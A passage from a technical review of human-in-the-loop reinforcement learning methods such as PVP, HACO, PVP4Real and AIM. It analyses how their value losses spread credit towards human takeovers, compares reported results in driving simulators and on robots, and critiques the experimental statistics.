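HACO's value is half that of the +1 reward in both examples, and some algebra shows why. For any TD target y, the part of its loss that contains the human action's value is:

(Q − y)² − Q = (Q − [y + ½])² − y − ¼

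The last two terms don't affect training, because y comes from the frozen target network. The rest is an ordinary TD loss with a reward of ½ added to the target. HACO's linear term therefore has exactly the same effect on the human action as giving the agent an extra reward of ½ for every human step.

This is half the +1 reward that Peng, Mo and colleagues rejected. Without a task reward or an entropy bonus, halving the reward does not change which human steps the agent prefers, which helps explain why Li and colleagues needed a penalty for takeovers.

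The size of this hidden reward depends on the weight of the linear term. With a weight of 10, which HACO's original MetaDrive settings appear to use, the reward would be 5 per human step. Peng, Mo and colleagues list a weight of 1 for their own runs of HACO, so its poor scores in those runs may not be strictly comparable with the original scores.

PVP's loss behaves differently because the label is a fixed destination. If the TD loss has weight w, the loss on the human action is (Q − 1)² + w(Q − y)², and the value settles at:

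Q = (1 + w·y) / (1 + w)

This is a weighted average of the label and the TD target. With w = 0, the value at C would be 1, but no value would propagate to B or A. Equal weights give the 0.5 in the first table. Peng, Mo and colleagues' printed formula averages the label loss over human records and the TD loss over all records. Since half of each batch consists of human records, the formula taken literally gives w = 0.5 for a human record and a value of 0.67 at C.

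Ordinary takeovers last longer than one step but not forever. The next table gives the value at the start of a takeover that lasts until the end of the episode, again with γ = 0.99.

| Length of takeover | +1 reward | HACO's linear loss | PVP's squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 steps | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.96 |
| 25 steps | 22 | 11 | 0.99 |
| 250 steps | 92 | 46 | 0.99 |

Under PVP's loss, an agent gains something by extending a takeover from one step to five (half a second in MetaDrive), but almost nothing by extending it further. Under HACO's linear loss, it keeps gaining for hundreds of steps.

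### How value leaks to the states before a takeover

If the agent could have changed lanes at B, staying in its lane was the mistake that made the takeover necessary. HACO's and PVP's losses still give that mistake a value of 0.45.

By contrast, when an agent drives perfectly around an empty circular road, nobody ever needs to take over. None of its steps has a label, so the TD loss alone sets their values. These values must satisfy Q = 0.9Q, which is true only when Q is 0. A value that starts at 1 shrinks by a tenth each time the target network is updated to match the current one, and after 50 updates it is about 0.005.

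Suppose the road forks. The branch to the circular road has a value of 0, and the branch to A has a value of 0.9 × 0.405 = 0.36. The agent takes the branch to A, even though a person had to rescue it there. PVP's limit on values doesn't prevent this, because the branch to A still has a positive value. The limit removes most of what the agent gains by prolonging a takeover, but the agent still gains from having one.

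The margin loss avoids this leak because both branches have a value of 0. But the critic then can't rank the branches at the fork, and it learns nothing about A or B from what the person did at C. The TD loss carries C's value back to B whether B was a sensible approach or a blunder, so the same process produces both the useful propagation and the harmful leak. If the van was unavoidable, a positive value at B is reasonable, because B leads to a state where the agent has learned what to do. The positive value is harmful if another route would have avoided the van.

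Adding a task reward doesn't stop the leak. *Q-OIL* tested simulated robot arms that received a reward for finishing the task and a bonus for every human step. With a single critic, success fell as the bonus rose from 0.01 to 0.5. Using separate critics for the bonus and the task prevented this. The largest bonus equals the half-point implicit in HACO's loss. At γ = 0.99, a 25-step takeover would earn about 11 points from a bonus of 0.5 but only 0.22 from a bonus of 0.01, so the larger bonus could easily outweigh a task reward given once at the end.

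Liu and colleagues looked for inflated values in HIL-SERL, a robot learning method that combines a success reward with human takeovers. Within attempts that a person rescued, they examined the stretches that a separate model had flagged as poor control of the arm. On all five tasks, the critic's average value in these stretches was 0.02 to 0.11 higher than the return the robot went on to collect.

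This comparison probably understates the problem, because the recorded return includes the success the person brought about. If steering left at C earns a task reward of 1, the recorded return from B is 0.9. A critic that outputs 0.9 then shows no error by this measure, even if the agent would have hit the van without the person's help.

Some critics learn directly from recorded returns. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026) trains its critic to predict the discounted reward that followed each short sequence of actions. In the example with the task reward, the first recorded rescue would give B a target of 0.9 and A a target of 0.81, even before the actor had learned the correction. Luo, Wang and colleagues point out that such a critic also raises the values of mistakes the agent made before a recovery.

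Despite the leak, Wang and Wang's robot learned to pick up and insert a USB plug with 99% success in 30 minutes. Their actor imitates either its own action or a recorded one, whichever scores higher, instead of searching for the highest value, and this may limit the damage. They haven't yet reported the ablations that would separate the critic's effect from the actor's.

### What changes with a neural network

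A label at C changes only one entry in a lookup table, but in a neural network it also changes the values of similar states and actions, which can make the hard case much less severe.

B probably looks a lot like C, so the label of −1 for holding the lane at C also lowers the value of holding the lane at B. This counteracts the positive value arriving through the TD loss. In this way, the critic can learn a lower value for an earlier mistake even though nobody labelled it.

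Labels on ordinary driving can also hold up the value of a well-driven stretch. PVP's participants supplied such labels when they drove the opening episodes themselves. Suppose the network can't distinguish the agent's steady driving from the person's, so that both train a single value, and one record in every n has a +1 label. An endless stretch of such driving then settles at:

Q = 1 / (1 + n(1 − γ))

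With γ = 0.99, this is 0.91 if one record in ten has a label and 0.50 if one in a hundred does. One step before a long takeover, the value is about 0.98. The choice at the fork is therefore between 0.98 and 0.91 instead of between 0.98 and 0, and other errors in the network could matter more than such a small difference. Nobody has measured how far PVP's labels spread.

The same generalisation can make things worse. A sharp left turn that was right at 15 metres may also get a high value at 60 metres, where the road is clear. The low label for holding the lane can also spread to places where holding the lane is correct. *Q-OIL* lists as a limitation that its bonus spreads to similar steps and so influences exploration beyond the takeovers.

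In an extreme case, two situations look identical to the network. The notes to PVP's released code, metadriverse's *pvp*, describe this problem in MiniGrid, a set of small grid-world puzzles. The agent sees only a 7 × 7 patch of the grid and has no memory, so the demonstrator always went around the room counterclockwise until reaching the door.

Suppose a less consistent person turns left half the time and right the other half, and the agent proposes the opposite turn each time. Each turn gets the labels +1 and −1 equally often. With equal weights, the loss for each turn is (Q − 1)² + (Q + 1)² + (Q − y)², which is smallest at Q = y/3. If both turns have the same TD target, the critic gives them the same value, although neither of the person's choices was wrong.

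Several of the exact numbers above therefore don't hold for a network. The values at A, B and C share parameters, so they needn't fall by a factor of 0.9 at each step. The TD loss can also affect the replaced action's value, because the agent may have carried out similar actions in similar states. Even in the table, HACO's loss would stop falling if the person sometimes let the car hold its lane at C. If the person replaced that action nine times for every time the car carried it out, the action's value would settle 4.5 below its TD target.

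The example's least accurate prediction about networks is that HACO's linear loss separates good and bad actions ever more widely. When Peng, Mo and colleagues plotted the values from a network trained with that kind of loss, they were much larger than PVP's, but the values of the actions the car carried out were hard to tell apart from those of the actions the agent proposed. PVP's values showed a clear gap between the two. The reward of one half still holds in a network, since the algebra applies to each record separately, but it no longer determines the final values by itself.

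Live training also changes the data, which would change the results even with a table of values. Once the agent has learned to steer left at C, it does so without a takeover, and its own steps enter the data without labels. If training uses nine such steps for every human one, the TD loss has ten times the weight of the label for that action, and PVP's formula gives 1/11, or about 0.09, instead of 0.5. PVP slows this decline by sampling human and agent records equally. As the value at C falls, so does the positive value that spread back to B and A.

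## How well PVP works in simulators and on robots

PVP worked despite the leak of value towards takeovers. After about an hour of supervision, its simulated cars reached their destination on most drives along unseen roads. Peng, Mo and colleagues tested the method with real people in four simulated environments, and Peng, Liu and Zhou later tested a modified version, PVP4Real, on two mobile robots. However, most comparisons with other human-supervised methods rely on single runs, and the robot tests compared PVP4Real only with behaviour cloning.

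### Five students and four environments

The participants were five college students aged 20 to 30, all with a driving licence and experience of video games. Each practised until they had completed at least ten successful episodes. They then trained agents with PVP and the competing methods in random order, so that their growing skill wouldn't favour whichever method came last.

| Environment | Task | Agent's input | Person's controls | Tested on new scenes |
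|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | drive through heavy traffic and obstacles | sensor readings | keyboard, gamepad or wheel | yes |
| CARLA | drive random routes in one town | top-down image | wheel | no |
| GTA V | drive between set points | sensor readings | keyboard | yes |
| MiniGrid | open a door and reach a goal | nearby grid squares | keyboard | no |

GTA V is the commercial video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which the team adapted for driving experiments.

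Each reinforcement learning baseline was run five times. Experiments that needed a person had fewer runs. The results for the other human-supervised methods and the ablations include no measure of spread, so they appear to come from single runs.

Peng, Mo and colleagues also tested each agent at several points in training and reported only the best checkpoint, which inflates every method's results. If an agent's true success rate were 80% at each of ten checkpoints, and each checkpoint were tested on 50 drives, the best of the ten would score about 89% by chance alone.

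### Results against the other methods

The main comparison used MetaDrive with a keyboard. TD3 and SAC learned from the simulator's reward, with an extra penalty for crashes.

| Method | Human steps | All steps | Crashes in training | Crashes per test drive | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | – | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| SAC | – | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Behaviour cloning | 30,000 | 30,000 | – | 2.17 | 0.073 |
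| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 1.98 | 0.045 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 1.46 | 0.465 |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 1.65 | 0.139 |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 0.90 | 0.857 |
| Human driver | 30,000 | 30,000 | 39 | 0.39 | 0.97 |

PVP beat TD3 with 4% as much driving, and the person was in control for about 24 minutes of it. PVP also needed the fewest steps of human driving, but the counts for HG-DAgger and Intervention Weighted Regression probably include the 30,000 steps of recorded driving that Li and colleagues gave both methods as a warm-up, which would exaggerate the gap. Without the warm-up, the person training Intervention Weighted Regression would have driven 5,800 of 15,000 steps, or 39%, against 37% for PVP.

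PVP's car crashed almost once per test drive, about twice as often as TD3's. Drives with crashes can still count as successes, because the car only has to reach its destination. Supervision didn't make training safer per step. PVP's runs had 1.9 crashes per thousand steps and TD3's had 1.7, although TD3's figure includes long stretches after it had learned to drive. PVP had fewer training crashes in total because its training was much shorter.

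In CARLA, each human-supervised method trained for 24,000 steps. PVP succeeded on 73% of test routes, compared with 60% for Intervention Weighted Regression, 47% for HG-DAgger and 40% for HACO. TD3 never completed a route, even after a million steps. All the single-run success rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 test drives per agent. If so, PVP's lead over Intervention Weighted Regression is about two drives. PVP has a clearer lead in the average share of each route completed, 92% against 69%, and this measure is more informative because it gives credit for partial progress.

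PVP succeeded fastest in GTA V, where training took 16 minutes and 20,000 steps. The person drove for 1,200 of those steps, or 40 seconds at the game's 30 steps a second. TD3 needed 300,000 steps to perform similarly. However, the experiment was small, with two training scenes and one test scene.

In MiniGrid's two-room puzzle, PVP learned to open the door and reach the goal, while a DQN rewarded only at the goal failed. A person can lead the PVP agent straight to the door, but the DQN has to find the whole sequence of actions by chance. The GTA V and MiniGrid experiments didn't compare PVP with other human-supervised methods, so they show that PVP works in those environments but not that it works better than copying the person.

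### What the participants thought

The participants also scored the methods from 1 to 5 on compliance, meaning how well the agent did what they intended, and performance, meaning how well they thought it learned the task.

| Method | Compliance | Performance | Stress (5 = most relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| HACO | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
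| PVP | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

PVP scored highest on every question, but with only five participants, its lead over Intervention Weighted Regression on stress is negligible. The clearest result is that HACO was tiring to supervise. The questionnaire may have biased the answers slightly, because its examples of bad behaviour include agents that forget what they have learned or never learn to accelerate, which are faults in HACO that the team designed PVP to fix.

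### Which parts of PVP matter

Removing the TD loss reduced performance the most. The success rate in MetaDrive fell from 0.857 to 0.220, although the person drove almost as much as before (13,500 steps compared with 14,600). The agent's average return fell less sharply, from 354 to 252, so it usually drove a fair distance before failing. This is the best evidence that propagation contributes to PVP's performance.

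Peng, Mo and colleagues tested the other parts in CARLA:

| Version | Human steps | Route completed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PVP | 6,600 | 92% | 73% |
| With the task's reward added | 4,400 | 79% | 47% |
| Without equal sampling | 2,800 | 62% | 33% |
| Without the agent's own data | 4,200 | 71% | 33% |
| Conservative Q-Learning loss instead of squared labels | 8,000 | 62% | 27% |
| With a random policy | 12,300 | 40% | 20% |

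Every change made the agent worse, but the order of the bottom four means little if one test drive is worth nearly seven points.

The amount of human help also varied between versions, because people react to how the agent drives. In the run without equal sampling, the person drove less than half as many steps as in the full version. That agent may have done worse because takeovers were too rare in its training batches, or because it received fewer of them overall.

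The random policy received almost twice as much help as full PVP and still did worst. Participants said that the car kept oscillating and would suddenly head for the side of the road before they could respond. This result doesn't isolate the effect of randomness, because the team had to replace TD3 with SAC to get a random policy. A steady agent may be easier to supervise, but steadiness alone doesn't explain why PVP beats HACO, since removing the randomness from HACO lowered its success rate from 40% to 20%.

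### Why HACO did so badly

HACO succeeded on 83% of test drives in the paper that introduced it, but on only 14% in PVP's main comparison. Peng, Mo and colleagues also ran both methods with other controls:

| Experiment | Controls | Steps | HACO success | PVP success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | wheel | 30,000 | 0.83 | – |
| *HAIM-DRL* | wheel | 30,000 | 0.83 | – |
| Peng, Mo and colleagues | wheel | 40,000 | 0.355 | 0.808 |
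| Peng, Mo and colleagues | keyboard | 40,000 | 0.139 | 0.857 |
| Peng, Mo and colleagues | gamepad | 40,000 | 0.0 | 0.920 |

The PVP paper attributes HACO's worse result with a gamepad to the extreme stick inputs that people give, which HACO's unbounded loss keeps reinforcing. Extreme inputs are rarer with a keyboard because each key press changes the steering or throttle by only a small increment. The paper explains HACO's better result with a wheel in the same way.

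A separate test on a straight CARLA road supports part of this account. As training went on, HACO's steering became unsteady and drifted away from zero, while PVP's agents learned to hold the lane. The ablation with the Conservative Q-Learning loss gives similar evidence. It used a steering wheel, so unbounded values may do harm even without a gamepad.

Extreme inputs can explain why HACO did worse with a gamepad than with a wheel, but they can't easily explain its drop from 0.83 to 0.355 with the same kind of control and 10,000 more training steps.

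The two versions of HACO differed in more than the weight on the human-action loss. Li and colleagues trained on batches of 1,024 records with a learning rate of 0.0001, while the rerun used batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.0003. Peng, Mo and colleagues also wrote most of their code with a different library, Stable-Baselines3. The 0.83 in *HAIM-DRL* came from training with RLlib, the library Li and colleagues used, and a supervisor with seven years of driving experience. Any of these differences could matter, but nobody has tested them separately.

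Among the other baselines, HG-DAgger scored 0.04 in Li and colleagues' experiment with a wheel and 0.045 in the later one with a keyboard, while Intervention Weighted Regression fell from 0.64 to 0.465. HACO's fall was four times as large as Intervention Weighted Regression's, so the change of device and supervisor didn't hurt all methods equally. A weakness in HACO's loss function could explain the difference, but so could a rerun with poor settings.

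Chance is a less likely explanation. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) gives an idea of how much MetaDrive results can vary, though it used a different method and task. Across training runs with identical settings, the share of test drives that ended in a catastrophe ranged from 8% to 50% on easy roads and from 0% to 48% on hard ones, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With that much variation, two single runs of the same method would differ by more than 33 points about one time in twenty.

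With the steering wheel, HACO was 45 points below PVP and 47 below its own earlier result, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. PVP's result in MetaDrive dropped 10 points when the team added a reward, which is well within the range that chance could produce.

A later experiment makes PVP's lead over HACO more credible. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) trained each method five times with real people and only 10,000 steps. PVP averaged 46% success and HACO 11%. But two of the three researchers also worked on PVP, so this isn't an independent check.

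### PVP4Real adds cloning to the actor

PVP4Real trains the actor on the human actions as well as on the critic's values:

actor loss = −Q(s, actor's action) − log π(a_H|s)

The first term applies to all records and the second only to takeovers. The second term shrinks as π(a_H|s), the probability that the actor gives to the human action, increases. The critic's loss is the same as in PVP.

Suppose the person steers sharply left 15 metres from the van, while the actor outputs a slight left. Early in training, the critic may give both angles nearly the same value, so the first term barely changes the actor's output. The cloning term pulls it towards the sharper angle from the first record. The critic still provides some guidance in states where nobody took over.

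Cloning also keeps the actor near actions that the critic has labels for, so the actor is less likely to learn an untried steering angle that the critic has wrongly given a high value. But the actor copies the person's bad corrections, even when the critic gives another action a higher value.

Peng, Liu and Zhou first tested PVP in MetaDrive, with a simulated expert so they could repeat each experiment over eight random seeds. The expert was a PPO policy that had trained for 20 million steps and reached its destination about 80% of the time. The expert took over whenever the agent's action had a probability below 0.05 under the expert's policy.

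Within 40,000 steps, PVP4Real completed more of the task than EIL and HACO with less intervention. Its only claimed advantage over PVP is that it needed less intervention. Some of that reduction may come from the takeover rule, which checks whether the agent acts like the expert, because the cloning term trains the agent to imitate the expert. The reduction might be smaller with a human supervisor who accepts several ways of passing the van.

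### Two robots in 15 minutes

The robots were a four-wheeled delivery robot from Coco Robotics and a four-legged Unitree Go2. Both started without pretraining or a reward, and a person corrected them with a joystick. The learned policy set forward and turning speeds five times a second, and the robots' own controllers turned these into motor commands.

In the navigation task, the delivery robot had to travel along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide without hitting objects or people. Its input was raw colour and depth images from the last five steps, which the network had to learn to interpret from scratch. In the person-following task, both robots had to keep about four metres behind a walking person. The input was much simpler, because existing software supplied the position and size of a box around the person in the camera image.

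Each policy trained for 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision. Peng, Liu and Zhou report that training finished within 15 minutes, including delays from hardware and computation. Their project page instead lists 20 minutes for navigation and 10 for following.

The table gives success rates over 20 trials per test. Behaviour cloning trained on about 2,000 steps of human demonstrations.

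| Robot and task | Test | Behaviour cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot, navigation | clear corridor | 25% | 100% |
| | fixed obstacle | 50% | 85% |
| | moving person | 45% | 90% |
| | emergency stop | 60% | 100% |
| Delivery robot, following | straight line | 100% | 100% |
| | left curve | 60% | 80% |
| | right curve | 60% | 100% |
| | sudden stop | 45% | 85% |
| Go2, following | straight line | 80% | 100% |
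| | left curve | 60% | 100% |
| | right curve | 100% | 100% |
| | sharp turn | 0% | 100% |
| | sudden stop | 80% | 100% |

The delivery robot learned to steer from camera images in an impressive 15 minutes, but it was far from reliable. It failed at 3 of 20 fixed obstacles, either hitting them or getting stuck. At that rate, it would get past four obstacles in a row only about half the time, assuming the attempts are independent. While following a person, it failed on 4 of 20 left curves and 3 of 20 sudden stops, either losing track of the person or ending up less than one metre or more than five metres away. Even its perfect scores of 20 out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

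The most striking result came from the sharp-turn test, in which the person walked off at a right angle as soon as the trial began. This had never happened during training. Behaviour cloning failed every time, turning the wrong way after it lost sight of the person, while PVP4Real always succeeded. Peng, Liu and Zhou attribute the failures to the cloning data, which contained few examples of how to recover because a skilled demonstrator rarely loses sight of the target. PVP4Real did lose sight of the target during training, through its own mistakes, and the supervisor then corrected it.

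This explanation credits live correction, which HG-DAgger also uses, but without a value function. Peng, Liu and Zhou didn't run HG-DAgger or the original PVP on the robots, so we can't tell from their results how much the value labels, the TD loss or the new cloning term contributed.

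## Using a learned value to decide when to call the human

PVP and PVP4Real need little human driving, but somebody still has to watch every step in case a takeover is needed. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses a surrogate value function to remove most of that watching. Its method, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), reverses PVP's labels, so the human action gets −1 and an agent action that differs from it gets +1. A high value therefore means that a person would probably step in, and the agent asks for help when its proposed action scores high enough.

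AIM uses its critic only to decide when to call the human. A separate policy does the driving and learns by cloning the human's actions, as in HG-DAgger. AIM doesn't train the policy to maximize the critic's value, so the agent has no incentive to provoke takeovers. A bad critic calls the human unnecessarily or fails to call when the agent is in danger, but it doesn't directly push the policy towards bad actions.

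### Labels that follow the agent

For each human record, the loss is:

label loss = (Q(s,a_H) + 1)² + f · (Q(s,a_R) − 1)²

The switch f is 1 if the squared distance between a_R and a_H is above a threshold ε, and 0 otherwise. With discrete actions, f is 1 whenever the two differ.

In PVP, a_R is the action the agent proposed at the time, and it keeps its label for as long as the record stays in the buffer. In AIM, a_R is whatever the current policy would do in the recorded state, so the label changes as the agent learns. Suppose the person steered left by 0.6 at 15 metres from the van, and ε is 0.05:

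| Agent's steering at 15 m | Squared distance from 0.6 | Label on the agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 (hold lane) | 0.36 | +1 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | none |

In the last row, 0.5 has no label, but the human action at 0.6 is labeled −1, and a network will probably assign similar values to similar steering angles. With only four discrete actions, the change is abrupt. Holding the lane can keep its +1, but the agent now proposes steering left, which has −1.

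Ensemble-DAgger, an older method, uses a threshold on uncertainty instead. It trains several policies and requests help when their actions disagree too much. In Cai and colleagues' MetaDrive runs, it used five policies and a fixed variance threshold of 0.001. If all five hold the lane at 15 metres, the variance is zero and the agent doesn't request help, although all five would hit the van. If they later learn to steer left by 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, the variance is 0.005 and the agent requests help, even if all five angles clear the van.

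Cai and colleagues show both errors in MetaDrive recordings. The uncertainty estimate did not trigger a request when a car ahead suddenly turned right, and later triggered one on a curve that the agent could already handle.

AIM's main competitor, Thrifty-DAgger, introduced in *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), requests human help when its group of policies indicates that a state is unfamiliar or when a separate critic predicts a high risk of failure. It also updates its thresholds during training, so the criticism of fixed thresholds applies mainly to Ensemble-DAgger.

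### Two thresholds and a training loop

AIM starts with one or two drives in which the person watches and takes over as usual. After that, it uses two thresholds:

- **β, for calling the person:** the agent requests help when Q(s,a_R) > β. To set β, AIM computes the value of the current policy's action in states from the agent buffer and takes the 95th percentile.
- **ε, for returning control:** the person stops driving when the squared distance between the two actions is at most ε, which is the average squared distance over the human records after the opening drives.

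```
person supervises one or two drives; train the critic; set β and ε
at every later step:
    the agent proposes a_R in state s
    if Q(s, a_R) > β:
        repeat:
            the person acts; store (s, a_H, s′) in the human buffer
            train the policy to copy the human buffer
        until the agent's proposal is within ε of the human action
    carry out the agent's action; store it in the agent buffer
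    critic: reduce label loss + TD loss
    recompute β
```

Requests become rarer only if the agent now drives mainly through states whose values rank low compared with those of its older states. Cai and colleagues say that requests become rarer because the values fall as the agent improves, but that can't be the whole explanation, because β is a percentile of the values and falls with them. If every value dropped by 0.5, β would too, and the same 5% of states in the buffer would lie above it. The person's total workload can also fall because takeovers get shorter.

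On a simple test road with cones and a roadblock, AIM's agent asked for help only near the obstacles after 2,000 training steps. By 4,000 steps it no longer asked at all, while Thrifty-DAgger's agent still asked near the obstacles.

### What the highest next value means

AIM adds PVP's reward-free TD loss, whose target is γ · max over a′ of Q⁻(s′,a′). In PVP's DQN version, the maximum selects the action the agent would take next, but in AIM it selects the next action most likely to require help, even if the agent would never take it.

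With γ = 0.9, a value of +1 for holding the lane at 15 metres gives 0.9 at 30 metres and 0.81 at 45 metres, so the agent can call the person before it reaches the van.

The trouble starts once the agent has learned to steer left at 15 metres. In a table of values, holding the lane there still has +1, so the maximum still selects it and the warning at 30 metres stays. A target that used the agent's own next action would withdraw it:

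| TD target for holding the lane at 30 m | Agent still holds its lane at 15 m | Agent has learned to steer left |
|---|---|---|
| Highest next value (AIM's formula) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Value of the agent's own next action | 0.9 | −0.9 |

A neural network may do better than the table, because no label reinforces the old +1 any longer, so it can fade. The formula is also hard to apply literally in MetaDrive, where finding the highest value would mean searching over all steering angles. Cai and colleagues don't explain how they handle this. If their code uses the policy's own next action instead, as TD3 does, the MetaDrive version already has the better target and only the MiniGrid version has the problem.

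The maximum also gives the two labels unequal influence, because one action with a high value is enough to raise the alarm at the previous state, while a −1 has no effect there unless every other action's value is low too. An untrained action can cause a false alarm in the same way if, for instance, nobody has braked at 15 metres and the network happens to give braking a value of 0.7.

False alarms can prevent the agent from calling the human about real dangers. If more than 5% of the states in the agent buffer still have outdated warning values of 0.9, β is at least 0.9, and a new hazard with a value of 0.85 does not trigger a call.

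A lower β also gives the human more warning. At AIM's γ of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a hazard with a value of 1 triggers a request about one second ahead if β is 0.9, and about five seconds ahead if β is 0.6.

### A neural network as the expert

The experiments used a driving policy in place of a human expert. The policy was trained for 20 million steps with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that also limits safety violations. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. For HG-DAgger and PVP, every training step counts toward this limit because the expert has to watch throughout, while for AIM and the other methods that request help, only the steps in which the expert acts count.

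| Method | MetaDrive: expert steps / all steps | Success | MiniGrid: expert steps / all steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 2,000 / 2,000 | 0.33 | 2,000 / 2,000 | 0.01 |
| HG-DAgger | 900 / 2,000 | 0.61 | 200 / 2,000 | 0.20 |
| PVP | 400 / 2,000 | 0.62 | 200 / 2,000 | 0.34 |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 2,000 / 3,600 | 0.60 | 2,000 / 5,600 | 0.38 |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 2,000 / 9,500 | 0.58 | 2,000 / 7,400 | 0.42 |
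| AIM | 1,900 / 7,700 | 0.82 | 400 / 4,400 | 0.63 |
| Expert | – | 0.84 | – | 0.78 |

The MetaDrive results average the best checkpoints of five runs. AIM almost matched its expert, and its lead over Thrifty-DAgger was much larger than the spread between runs. In MiniGrid, where the agent must open a series of doors, AIM also needed only a fifth as many expert steps as Thrifty-DAgger.

In MetaDrive, PVP used about a fifth as much expert driving as AIM, but its agent also got only about a quarter as much practice. The comparison is fair if watching the agent is as tiring for the expert as driving, but if watching is much easier, PVP should have been run for longer.

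The demonstrations AIM requested were also useful as training data. Cai and colleagues discarded the demonstrations from the opening drives and cloned a new policy from only the requested ones. It did about as well as a policy cloned from the data PVP's expert provided while watching every step.

The abstract says AIM improves on Thrifty-DAgger by 40% in "human take-over cost and learning efficiency", while Cai and colleagues' project page says AIM cuts the expert's takeover cost by 40%. The table doesn't show a 40% cut. AIM used 5% fewer expert steps than Thrifty-DAgger in MetaDrive and 80% fewer in MiniGrid. The closest match is the MetaDrive success rate, which was 0.82 for AIM and 0.58 for Thrifty-DAgger, a relative increase of 41% with nearly the same number of expert steps. The 40% figure may come from the training curves, which show how many expert steps each method needed to reach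 a given level of performance.

The ablations support the TD loss despite its odd target. Without it, success in MetaDrive fell from 0.82 to 0.57, about the same as Thrifty-DAgger. Replacing the value labels with rewards gave 0.61, but this result is hard to interpret because that version, as printed, rewards the human action with +1 and the agent's with −1, the reverse of AIM's labels. If the code did the same, high values would mark the actions that need no help. The paper gives no measure of spread for either ablation.

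The simulated expert also made the task easier for AIM. In the opening drives, it took over whenever its action differed from the agent's by more than a set amount, the same rule AIM uses to assign +1. Real people step in for other reasons and may accept several ways of passing the van. The expert could also take control instantly, whereas a person who has been doing something else needs time to work out what is happening.

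### Requests to real people

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested a learned rule for requesting help with 20 people in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*. Each person supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor site, and also checked the objects it had detected. The critic estimated the value of two actions, carrying on and sending an alert. Its training reward depended on newly explored area, with a bonus for alerts that led to useful help, so it learned from the results of human help instead of treating every human action as correct.

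| Average per 10-minute session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

This is good evidence that using a learned value to decide when to call people can lead to fewer, better-timed calls, but it doesn't show that AIM's labels would do the same. It also suggests how much AIM's instant expert matters. The robot took 11 seconds on average to get going again after a learned alert, which is acceptable for a stuck robot but too long for a car 15 metres from a van.

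### Keeping poor steering away from the learner

AIM clones whatever the person does after a request, so it learns a clumsy policy from a clumsy driver. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan, ICLR 2025) avoids this by using a separate gating agent. The gating agent compares the long-term value of human and agent control in the current state and gives the human control when human control has the higher value.

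After each request for a takeover, the person says whether it was warranted and whether their latest stretch of driving was better than the one before. The gating agent learns from these judgements. The learner never trains on the human's steps. As in RLIF, it gets a reward of −1 for the step before a takeover and 0 for its other steps. The human's bad steering can therefore affect the learner only through the position it leaves the car in.

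Xue and colleagues tested this in MetaDrive with students who had little or no experience of the simulator, and added random control delays. Their agent succeeded on 40% of test drives, compared with 19% for RLIF and 17% for PVP, and it needed human involvement on 7,900 of 20,000 steps rather than on every step. Participants rated the concentration it required at 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.5 for PVP.

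The design depends on people being better at judging driving than at steering. That is plausible, but each stretch of human driving lasted only four steps, or 0.4 seconds at the step rate PVP used in MetaDrive, which gives a person very little to compare. Longer stretches did worse in the simulated robot tests. As in RLIF, the learner's reward also doesn't discourage the car from staying parked, unless the gating agent calls for help when progress stops.

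### Watching progress instead of agreement

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) bases its decisions on task progress. The labels for its proxy value rise evenly from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last in a recorded success, and are all 0 in a failure. Because these labels don't come from human actions, the proxy value isn't a surrogate in the sense used so far. Training also uses a TD loss and a small Conservative Q-Learning term.

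UniIntervene starts a recovery when the estimated value has risen by less than about 0.005 per step over the last eight steps. A rise from 0.40 to 0.42, for example, is only 0.0025 per step, which counts as stagnation. A low value alone doesn't trigger a recovery, since a robot arm may pass through awkward positions on its way to success. To recover, the system finds a similar failure in its memory, picks a high-value state that the robot later reached, and steers towards it with a separate recovery policy. A person takes over only if this fails or the situation looks unsafe.

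On five tasks with a real robot arm, adding UniIntervene to HIL-SERL cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. This is a stronger result than the rise in average success from 81% to 88%, which could be due to chance because each task had only 20 test attempts.

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) also uses progress to trigger requests for help, but takes the progress estimate from a general-purpose model. Its settings worked on eight tasks without retuning, whereas AIM has to train a new critic for each task. In the paper's real-robot experiments, Thrifty-DAgger often interrupted attempts that were going well.

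They acknowledge that their method reacts only after something has started to go wrong. UniIntervene's trigger is similarly limited, because it fires only once progress stalls. This delay is usually acceptable for a robot arm that keeps missing a slot. But a car driving towards a van parked in its lane makes steady progress until it hits the van, so AIM's early warning is more useful there, even with its false alarms.

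## Preferring one action to another in PPL and PACT

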